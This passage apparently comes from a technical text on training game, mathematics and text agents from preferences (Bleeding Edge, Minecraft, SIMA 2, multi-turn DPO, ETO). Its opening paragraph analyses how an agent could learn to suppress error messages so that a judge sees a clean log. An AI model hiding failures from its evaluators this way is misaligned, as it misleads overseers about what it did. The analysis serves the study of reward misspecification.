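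In their two examples, an agent installs software and a judge reads the log. In the first, the agent can attempt a difficult installation openly or suppress its error messages. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the judge cannot tell whether the agent skipped it or failed silently. A judge who thinks silent failure is unlikely prefers the clean log to a visible error, so the agent learns to suppress errors. In the second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. A sceptical judge assumes that the agent skipped the step, so the agent learns to produce a long, detailed log that the user doesn't want.

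One remedy is to model the judge's beliefs during training. In small tests with a simulated judge, this produced the optimal policy in three of four cases where standard training had failed, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. Even a perfect model of the judge may not be enough. If a successful installation looks the same with and without suppressed errors, only the average value of the two can be inferred from the judge's preferences, and a reward function that favours suppression fits the data equally well. Real people's beliefs are also unknown, and few people form a belief about every detail of a complex environment.

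Lang and colleagues also suggest combining many judgements based on partial views, which are easier to collect, with a few based on complete records. Another option is for the judge to question the policy about what it did, but when they wrote, nobody knew how to ensure truthful answers. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, modelled a judge's competence with two numbers, one for how deliberately the judge chooses and one for how well the judge knows the true reward. Their learner found better policies when given these numbers, and it could add new comparisons to old ones. This approach handles careless or misinformed judges, but the judge reading the installation log may be neither and still reward a failure that the log doesn't show.

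## A video-game agent trained to prefer one route

The simulated robots of 2017 learned from people's comparisons of short clips, starting from random behaviour. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave a video-game agent a much better start by first training it to imitate a large and varied dataset, then using supervised fine-tuning on a few good examples. They then fitted a reward model to preferences and trained the agent with reinforcement learning, following the same stages that produce a chatbot.

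The game is *Bleeding Edge*, an Xbox team game with four players on each side. A player appears at one of four nearby spawn points on a small island and runs to one of three jumppads, which launch the player onto the main island. A good run takes about ten seconds. People use all three jumppads, depending on where their opponents are. The researchers wanted one agent that always took the left jumppad and another that always took the right. Imitation alone would reproduce the human mixture of routes. Reinforcement learning from scratch was also unpromising, because an agent that pressed buttons at random never reached a jumppad.

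### From screen images to controller inputs

The agent receives only the image on the screen, with no map or coordinates. The researchers sampled the game ten times a second and shrank each image to 128 by 128 pixels. A convolutional encoder, a network that detects local patterns such as edges and combines them into larger shapes, turns each image into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. A transformer with 103 million parameters, modelled on the language model GPT-2, processes the latest 32 embeddings, which cover about three seconds of play. This history helps because the player controls the camera, so a jumppad may be out of view.

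The agent outputs the state of a game controller with 12 buttons and two joysticks. The left joystick moves the character and the right one turns the camera. Each joystick has two axes, and the researchers divided each axis into 11 buckets. An action therefore has 16 parts, which allow about 60 million combinations. The model gives a separate probability distribution for each part, so it doesn't need an output for every combination, and the log-probability of an action is the sum of 16 terms.

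### Learning to reach any jumppad

The base model learned from 9,875 hours of recorded human play, not filtered by skill. In 1,000 test episodes, it reached a jumppad 56 per cent of the time, most often the middle one, as people do. Jelley and colleagues attribute many of the failures to differences between the recordings and the test. The recordings included thirteen characters and the moments before each run, while the test always used the same character and began with an empty history.

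For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers chose 300 successful runs with the test character, 100 to each jumppad. The success rate rose to 89 per cent, with successes spread fairly evenly over the three jumppads. A model of the same size trained only on those 300 runs failed in about 20 per cent of episodes, roughly twice as often. The pretrained agent also recovered better from mistakes. If it missed a jumppad and hit the wall behind, it could turn around and come back, although none of the 300 runs showed this. The agent without pretraining kept running into the wall. Jelley and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, but it fits the theory of compounding errors, because the varied pretraining recordings covered situations that the clean demonstrations left out.

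### A reward model built on the policy

The fine-tuned agent could now reach every jumppad but favoured none. The researchers recorded 2,400 of its rollouts, using 1,000 to train reward models and 1,400 to test them. A program supplied the preferences by ranking rollouts that reached the chosen jumppad first, those that reached another jumppad second, and those that reached none last. Within each group, it ranked faster rollouts higher. The rollouts were compared only with one another, not with a human reference run. Ranking 15 rollouts gives 105 pairwise comparisons, and ranking 1,000 gives almost 500,000.

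The reward model reused most of the policy. The researchers left out the layers that choose the controller inputs, froze the rest and ran every rollout through it to get 1,024 numbers for each step. One small network reduced each step to three numbers, and another turned the numbers from all steps into a single score. This model scores only the complete rollout, unlike the 2017 reward model, which gave each step its own reward. Training used the Bradley-Terry loss described earlier.

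To find out whether the policy's embeddings helped, the researchers also trained reward models on random projections, in which a fixed random matrix turns each image into 512 numbers. The reward models that used the policy's embeddings ordered more than 90 per cent of the test pairs correctly after training on about 100 comparisons, which Jelley and colleagues estimate a person could supply in less than an hour. The models that used random projections did worse at every dataset size, and their results varied widely.

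For the right-hand jumppad, more comparisons lowered the random-projection models' accuracy to about 20 per cent, well below chance. Of the successful runs to that jumppad, 84 per cent began at the same spawn point. Jelley and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to prefer short runs from that point, whichever jumppad the runs reached. A reward model can compare runs from different spawn points, which the DPO loss does not allow, but it may then reward a favourable start instead of a good choice.

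The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of pretraining, because each of the policy's embeddings summarises up to 32 images in 1,024 numbers, while each random projection represents one image in 512. An untrained copy of the same transformer would have been a closer comparison.

### One score for each attempt

In the last stage, the agent played new episodes and the reward model scored each one. The researchers updated the policy with REINFORCE, one of the oldest and simplest reinforcement learning algorithms. Its loss for a single rollout is

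$$L_{\mathrm{REINFORCE}} = -\hat r(\tau) \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)$$

where $\hat r(\tau)$ is the score. This is the behaviour cloning loss applied to the agent's own rollout and multiplied by its score. A rollout with a score of 0.9 raises the probability of its actions nine times as strongly as one with a score of 0.1. As in trajectory-level DPO, every action in a rollout has the same weight, including any detour on the way to the right jumppad.

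Before using the scores, the researchers rescaled them so that the worst training rollout scored 0 and the best scored 1. They call this step crucial but often overlooked. Preferences fix only the differences between scores, so a reward model could give a failure 10 and a success 11. REINFORCE would then reinforce the failure almost as strongly as the success. The effect of the extra 10 points would average out over many episodes, but in a small batch it would obscure the useful signal. The scale of the scores matters too, because doubling them doubles each update.

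The agent played 9,600 episodes, which took about a day because the game runs in real time. The researchers updated the policy after every 16 episodes, for 600 updates in all. They trained only the final layers. They tried a KL penalty but found it unnecessary, probably because the frozen layers already limited how far the policy could move. The loss therefore had no reference policy. They chose REINFORCE over the more complex PPO because the only reward came at the end of each episode and they wanted to reinforce whole trajectories.

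When the goal was the left jumppad, the agents learned to reach it consistently with every reward model, even the one trained on 100 comparisons. More accurate reward models generally gave better results. But learning took most of the 600 updates, so the researchers added a stage called preference fine-tuning. They scored the reward model's training rollouts, selected the top fifth and trained the agent to imitate them before reinforcement learning began. This required no new episodes, and it improved the results with every reward model.

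### Why the right-hand route was harder

Without preference fine-tuning, agents trained to prefer the right jumppad reached it in only about 40 per cent of episodes after the same day of training, even though it seemed no harder to reach than the left one.

The fine-tuned agent's rollouts explain the difference. Successful runs to the left jumppad started fairly evenly from all four spawn points, but only 1 per cent of successful runs to the right jumppad started from the spawn points on the right. So in half of all episodes, the agent started where it almost never chose the route that would earn a high reward.

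By a rough calculation, there was little to learn from. If the fine-tuned agent reached the right jumppad in 30 per cent of its episodes, about a third of its successes, then only 3 episodes in 1,000 went there from a right-hand spawn point. At that rate, such an episode would appear in about one in every 21 batches of 16. An agent that always went right from the left-hand spawn points, and never from the right-hand ones, would succeed in 50 per cent of episodes. The observed 40 per cent is close to that limit.

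Supervised fine-tuning had made the agent more reliable but less varied. The 300 demonstrations included equal numbers of runs to each jumppad, but the agent still did not try every jumppad from every starting point. To check the explanation, Jelley and colleagues used the same reward models to train the base model without fine-tuning it first. Its routes were more diverse, and it learned to go left and right almost equally well. However, it learned more slowly than the fine-tuned agent and ended with a lower success rate. Coding agents can lose diversity in a similar way.

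Preference fine-tuning removed most of the imbalance. The agent learned to take the right jumppad within the original training budget, and the final left and right agents both succeeded in nearly every episode. The top fifth of the rollouts could have included very few runs at most from the right-hand spawn points to the right jumppad. Imitating that top fifth probably made the agent more inclined to go right from anywhere, which then produced enough successes for reinforcement learning.

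A preference can therefore reinforce only behaviour that the policy already samples. REINFORCE cannot strengthen a route until the agent tries it, even if the reward model gives that route the highest score. DPO on a policy's own rollouts has the same limit, because a success must occur before it can be the preferred trajectory in a pair. If successes are too rare, training needs another way to obtain them, such as demonstrations, easier starting points or more varied sampling.

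### How far the result reaches

The preferences in this experiment were synthetic and perfectly consistent. A game designer would make mistakes, and might care about a style of play that is hard to put into a rule. The program that ranked the rollouts could have directly rewarded the agent for reaching the correct jumppad, without a reward model, so the experiment shows that preferences can recover a goal that was already easy to define. It also covers only a ten-second task in one game, for which the researchers had more than a year of recorded play.

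Jelley and colleagues suggest having people rank several rollouts together to reduce the effort of human judgement. Ranking five rollouts gives ten comparisons, or two per rollout watched, whereas judging separate pairs gives half a comparison per rollout. The December 2025 revision of *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* recasts the work as a position paper. It argues that agents in general should be trained like language models, and presents the game experiment as a proof of concept.

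### What later game agents add

Later projects depend less on recordings of a single game. *NitroGen* (2026) applies behaviour cloning to hundreds of games. According to *Cortex* (2026), *NitroGen*'s dataset contains 40,000 hours of internet videos in which an overlay displays the player's controller inputs, so software can read the actions from the picture. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes actions as mouse movements, mouse clicks and key presses, which lets one model learn from many games and from ordinary computer programs. These projects extend the imitation stage, which determines what behaviour a later preference stage can choose from.

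In *Preference Goal Tuning*, Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024) started with Minecraft policies that follow a goal, represented as an embedding of 512 numbers. They froze the policy and used trajectory-level DPO to adjust only those numbers. The reference policy was the same network with its original goal embedding. In most tasks, they used the game's own reward to select the best rollouts as the preferred sides of the pairs and the worst as the rejected sides.

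Across 17 tasks, the method improved the GROOT policy by an average of 72 per cent relative to its starting performance. A few tasks with very low starting scores raise this average, and the median improvement was 34 per cent. On six tasks, the researchers also compared the method with using DPO to train all 86 million parameters. Full training did as well or better on several tasks in familiar settings, but adjusting the goal alone did better on all six when the researchers changed details such as the landscape, the tools or the starting position. Jelley and colleagues, who trained only the final layers, also benefited from leaving most of the pretrained policy unchanged.

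Zhao and colleagues also found that imitating only the good rollouts was unreliable. GROOT's success rate at mining obsidian fell from 42 to 18 per cent with imitation, but rose to 57 per cent with DPO on preferred and rejected rollouts. Imitation made little difference on the other three tasks compared. They argue that imitation cannot suppress a common but poor behaviour. Preference fine-tuning in *Bleeding Edge* also imitated good rollouts, but only to prepare the agent for reinforcement learning.

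The Minecraft results confirm the exploration limit. Another policy, STEVE-1, had a success rate of zero on two tasks in familiar settings, both before and after preference training. Zhao and colleagues state that their method cannot work if the policy never produces a successful rollout. They used human rankings for only one task, climbing a hill, with 40 preferred and 40 rejected rollouts. The tuned agent ranked slightly higher than the original, but the researchers had little confidence in the ranking.

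Google DeepMind replaced the task-specific judge with a general model. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) fine-tuned a version of Gemini, Google's multimodal language model, to play 3D games. The agent receives video frames and an instruction, and writes its keyboard and mouse actions as text. Supervised training was essential here too, because without it Gemini models succeeded on only 3 to 7 per cent of the tasks in the training games.

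To improve the agent further in new games, the researchers had a separate Gemini model score videos of its attempts from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. They adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of trajectory pairs. They then trained the agent on its own scored attempts.

The SIMA Team tested this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not previously trained on. At first the agent passed the 50-point threshold on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds it passed on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. The same Gemini-based judge was used for both training and evaluation, so these results could partly reflect behaviour that suits the judge. A second test, in which a person gave the agent instructions,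 provides more independent evidence. An improved agent got much further through the game than the original and built a shelter within an hour.

The second agent had also practised on tasks chosen by another Gemini model to be probably achievable from the agent's current position. Achievable tasks help with the exploration problem because the agent is more likely to succeed on some attempts. The task-setting model could also focus on weak skills, such as using ASKA's unfamiliar crafting menu.

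Other recent work makes the judge more exact. *GTAGym* (2026) reconstructs missions from *GTA V* and checks success from the game engine's internal state, so the judge doesn't depend on what appears on the screen. *Apprentice* (2026) uses game-playing programs to provide demonstrations and to judge single steps. Step-by-step judgements give more detailed feedback than one score per attempt, but they require a program that already plays well.

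## A mathematics model that uses a code interpreter

Trajectory-level DPO is exact only if the history determines the environment's response. A code interpreter nearly meets this condition, because running the same code again normally gives the same output. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues trained language models to solve mathematics problems with Python code. They also worked out when the loss leads to the best policy and what is missing from the loss when the environment is random.

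### Questions, code and outputs

One test problem asks for the centre of a circle, given its equation. The model writes some reasoning and a block of Python code. A program runs the code and adds the output to the conversation, and the model continues from there. The attempt ends when the model gives a final answer or has taken six turns.

The history is the whole conversation so far. An action is one turn of up to 512 tokens, containing either reasoning and code or the final answer. The observation is the interpreter's output. Like a notebook, the interpreter runs all the code blocks so far in order, and it returns only the result or error message of the latest one. The output therefore depends only on the latest code and the earlier code in the history, unless the code draws random numbers without a fixed seed or reads the clock.

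The researchers masked the interpreter's output so that it did not contribute to the loss. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by changing the probability that the model assigns to that output, which would not improve the model's behaviour. Faulty code can also return long, garbled messages, and learning to predict them can damage the model's reasoning. Other agent training does the same. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) computes a multi-turn DPO loss on action tokens only, and *MIMESIS* (2026) excludes both tool outputs and a simulated user's messages from its reinforcement learning loss.

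### Deriving the loss backwards

When the probabilities of whole trajectories are put into the DPO formula, the environment's factors cancel, but this does not prove that the resulting loss leads to the best policy. DPO's closed-form solution assumes that the model chooses everything after the prompt. Applied to a whole trajectory, that solution would make high-scoring trajectories more likely partly by making favorable replies from the environment more likely, which no policy can do.

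Xiong and colleagues therefore start from an objective in which the policy controls only the actions:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big( r(\tau) - \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)\Big)$$

In an attempt with two actions, the model reads the question $h_0$, writes code $a_0$, receives the output $o_1$ and gives the answer $a_1$. The derivation starts with the answer. The history $h_1$ is fixed when the model chooses $a_1$, so this choice is the single-step problem that DPO already solves, with $h_1$ as the prompt and $Z(h_1)$ as the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

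The best average score the model can reach from $h_1$, after subtracting the KL penalty, is the soft value of $h_1$:

$$V(h_1) = \beta \log Z(h_1) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid h_1)\, e^{\,r(h_1,a)/\beta}$$

In the earlier example of two equally likely answers with scores of 1 and 0, the best policy for $\beta = 1$ gives the better answer 73 per cent of the time. The penalty for moving that far from the reference policy is 0.11, so the soft value is 0.62. The reference policy has an average score of 0.5.

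When the model writes its code, it does not yet have the output. The value of the code is therefore an average over the possible outputs:

$$Q(h_0, a_0) = \mathbb{E}_{o_1}\big(V(h_1)\big)$$

Choosing the code is another single-step problem, with $Q$ in place of the score. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each piece of code by $e^{Q/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This form is known as a Gibbs distribution. Longer attempts repeat the procedure from the last action back to the first, and at every step the logarithm of the solution gives

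$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)} = Q(h_t, a_t) - V(h_t)$$

For the last action, $Q$ is the score of the whole trajectory. For every earlier action, $Q$ is the expected soft value of the next history. Adding up the equations for all steps and solving for the score gives

$$r(\tau) = \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)} \;+\; V(h_0) \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{T-2} \Big( V(h_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big(V(h_{t+1}) \mid h_t, a_t\big)\Big)}_{C(\tau)}$$

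The starting value $V(h_0)$ depends only on the question, so it cancels when the two trajectories in a pair answer the same question. The last sum, $C(\tau)$, is luck, as in the analysis of regret, but measured in soft values. It is zero if every action has only one possible reply, and otherwise its size depends on how much the replies vary. Xiong and colleagues calculate that, with probability at least 90 per cent, it is no larger than four times the square root of the summed variances of its terms.

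Writing $S(\tau)$ for the sum of the log-ratios of the policy in training, the loss for a deterministic environment is

$$L_{\mathrm{M\text{-}DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, S(\tau_w) - \beta\, S(\tau_l)\big)$$

This is trajectory-level DPO, which Xiong and colleagues call multi-turn DPO (M-DPO). Their printed formula has the two sums in the opposite order, which would favour the rejected trajectory and must be a mistake. The loss was not new for agents. According to *SDPO* (2025), ETO, an earlier method for text agents, had extended DPO to whole sessions "without rigorous proof". *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) had also extended DPO to decision processes, again with deterministic transitions. Xiong and colleagues' derivation covers replies from outside the model and identifies the term that is missing when those replies are random.

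### A biased choice between a safe and a risky action

An agent that chooses once between two actions is enough to show the bias. The safe action always scores 7. The risky action scores 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so its average is 6. The agent should prefer the safe action.

Now a judge compares attempts according to the Bradley-Terry model. When the risky action pays off, it leads by 3 points and the judge prefers it 95 per cent of the time. When it fails, it trails by 7 and almost never wins. Overall, the judge prefers it with a probability of

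$$0.6\,\sigma(10-7) + 0.4\,\sigma(0-7) = 0.572$$

The loss depends only on which action each attempt took, so with unlimited data, training matches this average. The log-odds of 0.572 are +0.29, so training sets $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios to +0.29 in favour of the risky action. The correct value is −1, the gap between the average scores. The sigmoid causes the error because it is nearly flat for large differences. A defeat by 7 points counts for little more than a defeat by 3, so the frequent small wins outweigh the rarer large defeats.

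If the reference policy chooses each action half the time and $\beta = 1$, the trained policy takes the risky action in 57 per cent of attempts and averages 6.43, which is worse than the reference policy's 6.5. The best policy for the objective would take the risky action 27 per cent of the time and average 6.73. A smaller $\beta$ makes the problem worse. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy takes the risky action 95 per cent of the time, while the best policy almost never does. More comparisons don't help, because they only make the figure of 0.572 more precise.

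Scores that record only success or failure are less dangerous in a task with one choice. Suppose one action succeeds 80 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, and every pair matches a success with a failure. When a pair contains both actions, the more reliable one is preferred 73 per cent of the time. Training therefore ranks the actions correctly, although it fits a difference of 0.98 between them when their average scores differ by 0.2. Luck still adds noise, because a good action can be rejected if an unlucky reply follows it.

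A judge who compared regret, as in the model of Knox and colleagues, would prefer the safe action and avoid the bias. Reinforcement learning on the scores also avoids it, by averaging the results of many rollouts. The problem matters most for direct training in tasks such as conversation, where a person or another model gives unpredictable replies.

### Attempts to correct for luck

The repair that Xiong and colleagues propose is to estimate $C(\tau)$ and put it back into the loss as a margin:

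$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\, S(\tau_w) - \beta\, S(\tau_l) + C(\tau_w) - C(\tau_l)\big)$$

In the example, the risky action has a luck of +4 when it succeeds and −6 when it fails, and the safe action has none. A difference of −1 between the actions predicts the judge's choices exactly in both cases, since −1 + 4 = 3 and −1 − 6 = −7. Estimating luck in a real task would require training a value network to predict $V$, then sampling several possible replies to each action to find the expected value. This would lose much of DPO's simplicity, and Xiong and colleagues left it to future work. They proved that a theoretical version of their algorithm, which also estimates the environment's transition probabilities, learns efficiently in random environments under standard assumptions.

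The closest practical alternative is REFUEL, which Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, designed for conversations. The current policy generates part of a conversation, then writes two different replies at the same point and continues each version to the end. A reward model scores both conversations. Training then minimises

$$\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y' \mid h)} - \big(r(\tau) - r(\tau')\big)\Big)^2$$

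where $y$ and $y'$ are the two replies, $h$ is the history they share, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy from the previous round. A squared loss is smallest at the average of its targets, so luck averages out. Applied to the example, the targets are +3 in 60 per cent of pairs and −7 in the rest, which average to the correct −1. REFUEL needs no value network, but it requires numerical scores and an environment that can restart from the middle of a conversation. Text makes restarting easy, since one only has to feed the partial conversation back to the model.

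Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in conversations with a larger Llama model that played the user. GPT-4 then compared its replies with those of the original 8-billion-parameter model. After two rounds of training, REFUEL won an average of 56.6 per cent of comparisons over five turns, and the best DPO variant won 53.7 per cent. At the fifth turn, the rates were 58.6 and 52.4 per cent. These results do not show how much of the difference came from handling random replies, because REFUEL trained on every turn and that DPO variant trained only on the last.

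*Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) trains a value model together with the policy. It enforces the step-by-step relation between log-ratios and soft values derived above, but in the version without luck, so it still requires a deterministic environment. *DRIFT* (2026), which trains models to correct their wrong answers, also uses a deterministic environment, in which a checker responds to each wrong answer with a fixed message asking the model to try again.

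Theory suggests that random environments are manageable but require a more complex algorithm. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that in a deterministic environment the value function alone determines a trajectory's total reward, which allows a much simpler algorithm. Their algorithm for the general case learns the reward for each step and the value function jointly. Fitting the reward first and exploring afterwards can leave the agent stuck collecting uninformative data.

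*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) covers learning from recorded trajectories, including preference pairs. Its method also learns step rewards and a value function, and does not require deterministic transitions. The number of trajectories the method needs grows with the fourth power of the horizon, so a task twice as long needs sixteen times as many. Ren and Xie proved that no method can improve on this growth for numerical labels, even in a deterministic environment. None of these works adds the luck term to DPO as a margin.

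### Collecting attempts in rounds

Xiong and colleagues trained four models, each with 7 or 9 billion parameters. They first used supervised fine-tuning on 510,000 solutions that another language model had written with the help of code. They then ran three rounds of preference training, each on a different third of a set of 60,000 problems. These problems were variations on the training questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a collection of harder problems from fields such as algebra, geometry and number theory.

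In each round, the researchers sampled 30 attempts per problem, 20 from the current model and 10 from the previous round's model to keep the attempts varied. A program checked each final answer against the known one. The researchers then paired a random correct attempt with a random incorrect attempt at the same problem. They used no human judges or reference trajectories. Each round produced 15,000 to 20,000 pairs.

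The models had memorised some answers and could reach them despite faulty reasoning. The researchers therefore removed attempts with correct answers in which the model ignored an error from its last piece of code. Other attempts with correct answers but faulty reasoning could still be used as preferred trajectories.

In the derivation, a correct attempt (score 1) beats an incorrect one (score 0) only 73 per cent of the time. In these data the correct attempt always wins, so the loss keeps falling however wide the gap between the log-ratios grows, and training has to stop early. The researchers tested the model every 50 updates on problems they had set aside, and the best version usually appeared after 150 to 600 updates.

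They also tried a variant for unpaired labels called M-KTO, based on Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). It compares each attempt with a moving baseline $z_0$, the average of $S(\tau)$ over the current policy's own rollouts. With the weights used in these experiments, the losses for a single attempt are

$$L_{\text{correct}} = 1 - \sigma\big(\beta (S(\tau) - z_0)\big), \qquad L_{\text{incorrect}} = 1 - \sigma\big(\beta (z_0 - S(\tau))\big)$$

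Training with M-KTO raises the log-ratios of correct attempts above the baseline and lowers those of incorrect attempts below it. M-KTO could therefore learn from problems on which every attempt failed or every attempt succeeded, which provide no pairs for DPO. But the researchers drew correct and incorrect attempts from the same problems, so the experiments did not test this advantage. M-KTO also assumes that the environment is deterministic, because it treats the sum of log-ratios as the trajectory's score.

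### Results on two sets of problems

The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved, with GSM8K before the slash and MATH after it. RAFT is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct attempts, also in three rounds. "Unmasked DPO" includes the interpreter's output in the loss.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | RAFT | Unmasked DPO | M-DPO | M-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
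| Gemma 1.1, 7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 79.2 / 47.3 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 | 82.1 / 49.5 |
| CodeGemma 1.1, 7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 78.8 / 48.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 | 81.6 / 49.6 |
| Mistral v0.3, 7B | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 43.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 | 81.7 / 46.7 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 84.2 / 52.6 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 | 86.1 / 54.5 |

These results are from 2024, and newer models have far surpassed them. The comparisons between methods are still informative because each row starts from the same supervised model. M-DPO beat RAFT by 1.7 to 4.7 points, which supports the view that incorrect attempts contain useful information. M-DPO also beat its unmasked version in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain from masking. A single gap of this size could be chance, because GSM8K has only 1,319 test problems and a score near 84 per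 cent has a standard error of about one point. M-DPO and M-KTO performed similarly on three of the four models.

The 7-billion-parameter Gemma model ended up performing about as well as a 70-billion-parameter CodeLLaMA model that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning on solutions from the same collection. The CodeLLaMA model scored 84.6 per cent on GSM8K and 50.7 per cent on MATH.

### Fresh attempts and a moving reference policy

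The smaller Gemma model's GSM8K score rose from 77.5 per cent to 81.5, 82.5 and 83.9 over the three rounds, and its MATH score rose from 46.1 to 49.1, 49.7 and 51.2. Each round added new problems as well as new attempts, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the new attempts alone. The researchers then changed one part of the procedure at a time.

| Change | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9 | 51.2 |
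| Reference policy fixed at the supervised model | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ instead of 0.1 | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ instead of 0.1 | 82.8 | 49.7 |
| All attempts from the current model | 83.1 | 49.5 |
| 12 attempts per problem instead of 30 | 83.5 | 51.2 |
| 6 attempts per problem instead of 30 | 82.0 | 49.2 |
| Extra imitation loss on preferred attempts | 81.7 | 49.5 |

The choice of reference policy made the largest difference. In the standard procedure, the model from the previous round becomes the new reference, so the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total. In the ideal case, each round multiplies the policy's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so three rounds have the same effect as one round with $\beta/3$. With a fixed reference, every round has the same target policy, near the supervised model.

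The fixed version also finished below the 81.5 per cent that the standard procedure reached after one round. Both versions use the same reference in the first round, so the later rounds with a fixed reference apparently undid some of the first round's gain. Xiong and colleagues suspect that moving away from the supervised model is safe here because checking an answer is more reliable than scoring a chat reply. A fixed reference can help a model keep its other abilities, but they tested only mathematics, so they did not measure whether the moving reference weakened those abilities.

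A very small $\beta$ gave the largest improvement in the first round but smaller improvements later, because the policy quickly lost diversity and its new attempts were less useful for the next round. The same problem appeared when all 30 attempts came from the current model, and the MATH score stopped rising in the third round. Drawing a third of the attempts from the previous model helped, even though those attempts were slightly out of date. Correct attempts were scarce at the start. In the first round, the model solved 60 per cent of the problems at least once with 6 attempts per problem, 83 per cent with 12 and 92.5 per cent with 30. Over the three rounds, the share of correct attempts grew from 47 to 76 per cent, which made incorrect attempts scarcer.

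DPO can make even the preferred attempts less likely, and with a high learning rate the model's reasoning collapsed after a few updates. Lower rates and fresh attempts prevented this. A common remedy is to add the supervised loss on the preferred attempt, as *Training a Generally Curious Agent* does. Here it kept the preferred attempts more likely, with an average log-probability of −126 instead of −166 in the third round, but it lowered the final scores. Xiong and colleagues attribute the lower scores to a loss of diversity. When they started from a model with only 100 updates of supervised fine-tuning, the extra loss raised the GSM8K score after one round from 57.8 to 61.0 per cent. Imitation apparently helps while the model is still learning the format of the task but does harm after that.

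The researchers also gave each model several tries at every test problem and counted the problem as solved if any try was correct. Preference training raised this score when the models had few tries, but with more than 16, the preference-trained models solved about as many problems as the supervised ones. The training had made the models more likely to produce a correct solution on the first try, but the supervised models could already find almost all of those solutions with more tries.

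## Text agents trained on pairs of successful and failed attempts

In the mathematics experiments, the model wrote both attempts in every pair, which works only if it already succeeds sometimes. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) found in *Trial and Error* that Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small language model from 2023, completed none of the test tasks in a simulated science laboratory or household. Their method, exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), therefore takes the preferred attempt in most pairs from an expert. Researchers still test new methods on the paper's three text environments.

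### A shop, a laboratory and a household

In WebShop, the agent has to buy a product that fits a written request. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built the simulated site from 1.18 million Amazon products and collected 12,087 requests from crowd workers. The agent reads the request and a simplified text version of the current page, which may be a search page, a list of results, a product page or a page of further details. On the search page it types a query, and everywhere else it clicks one of the listed buttons. The attempt ends when it clicks "Buy", and a program then computes the reward:

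$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price within limit (1 or 0)}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

One request is for black-and-blue sneakers with puffy soles that are good in the rain and cost less than 90 dollars. It contains two attributes (waterproof and soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit. Buying the right shoe in the wrong colour earns 3/4. The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the reward for a different kind of product that shares the requested attributes. An attempt counts as a success only if the reward is 1, which trained human shoppers achieved 59.6 per cent of the time.

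*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) covers 30 kinds of task from primary-school science. In one, the agent must test whether a metal fork conducts electricity. It finds the fork, wires it into a circuit with a battery and a light bulb, checks whether the bulb lights up, and puts the fork in the matching answer box. The agent reads descriptions of rooms and objects, and types commands built from 25 kinds of action, such as "connect", "pour" or "focus on". Each completed subgoal adds to a score between 0 and 1, so a failed attempt can still get a partial score.

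In ALFWorld, an agent attempts household tasks, such as putting a hot apple in the bin. It reads what is in front of it and types commands to go somewhere, take or put down an object, open or close a container, switch something on, or clean, heat or cool an object. If a command is impossible, the environment returns "Nothing happened". The reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

### Pairing failures with an expert's trajectory

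ETO starts with behaviour cloning on expert trajectories. For WebShop, these came from people and from GPT-4, and Song and colleagues kept the GPT-4 attempts that earned a reward above 0.7. The ScienceWorld trajectories came from hand-written programs, and the ALFWorld trajectories came from people. Where trajectories had no thoughts, GPT-4 added a short one before each command. A thought and its command form one action. The loss excludes the environment's text, as it excluded the interpreter's output in the mathematics experiments.

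The cloned agent next attempts every training task once. Its trajectory and the expert's become a preference pair only if their rewards differ, and the one with the higher reward, usually the expert's, is preferred. Comparing rewards avoids assuming that every rollout is worse than the expert's, an assumption that can cause problems in traffic models. Training then minimises the trajectory-level DPO loss, with the cloned agent as the reference policy. In the next round, the updated agent attempts the same tasks and becomes the new reference.

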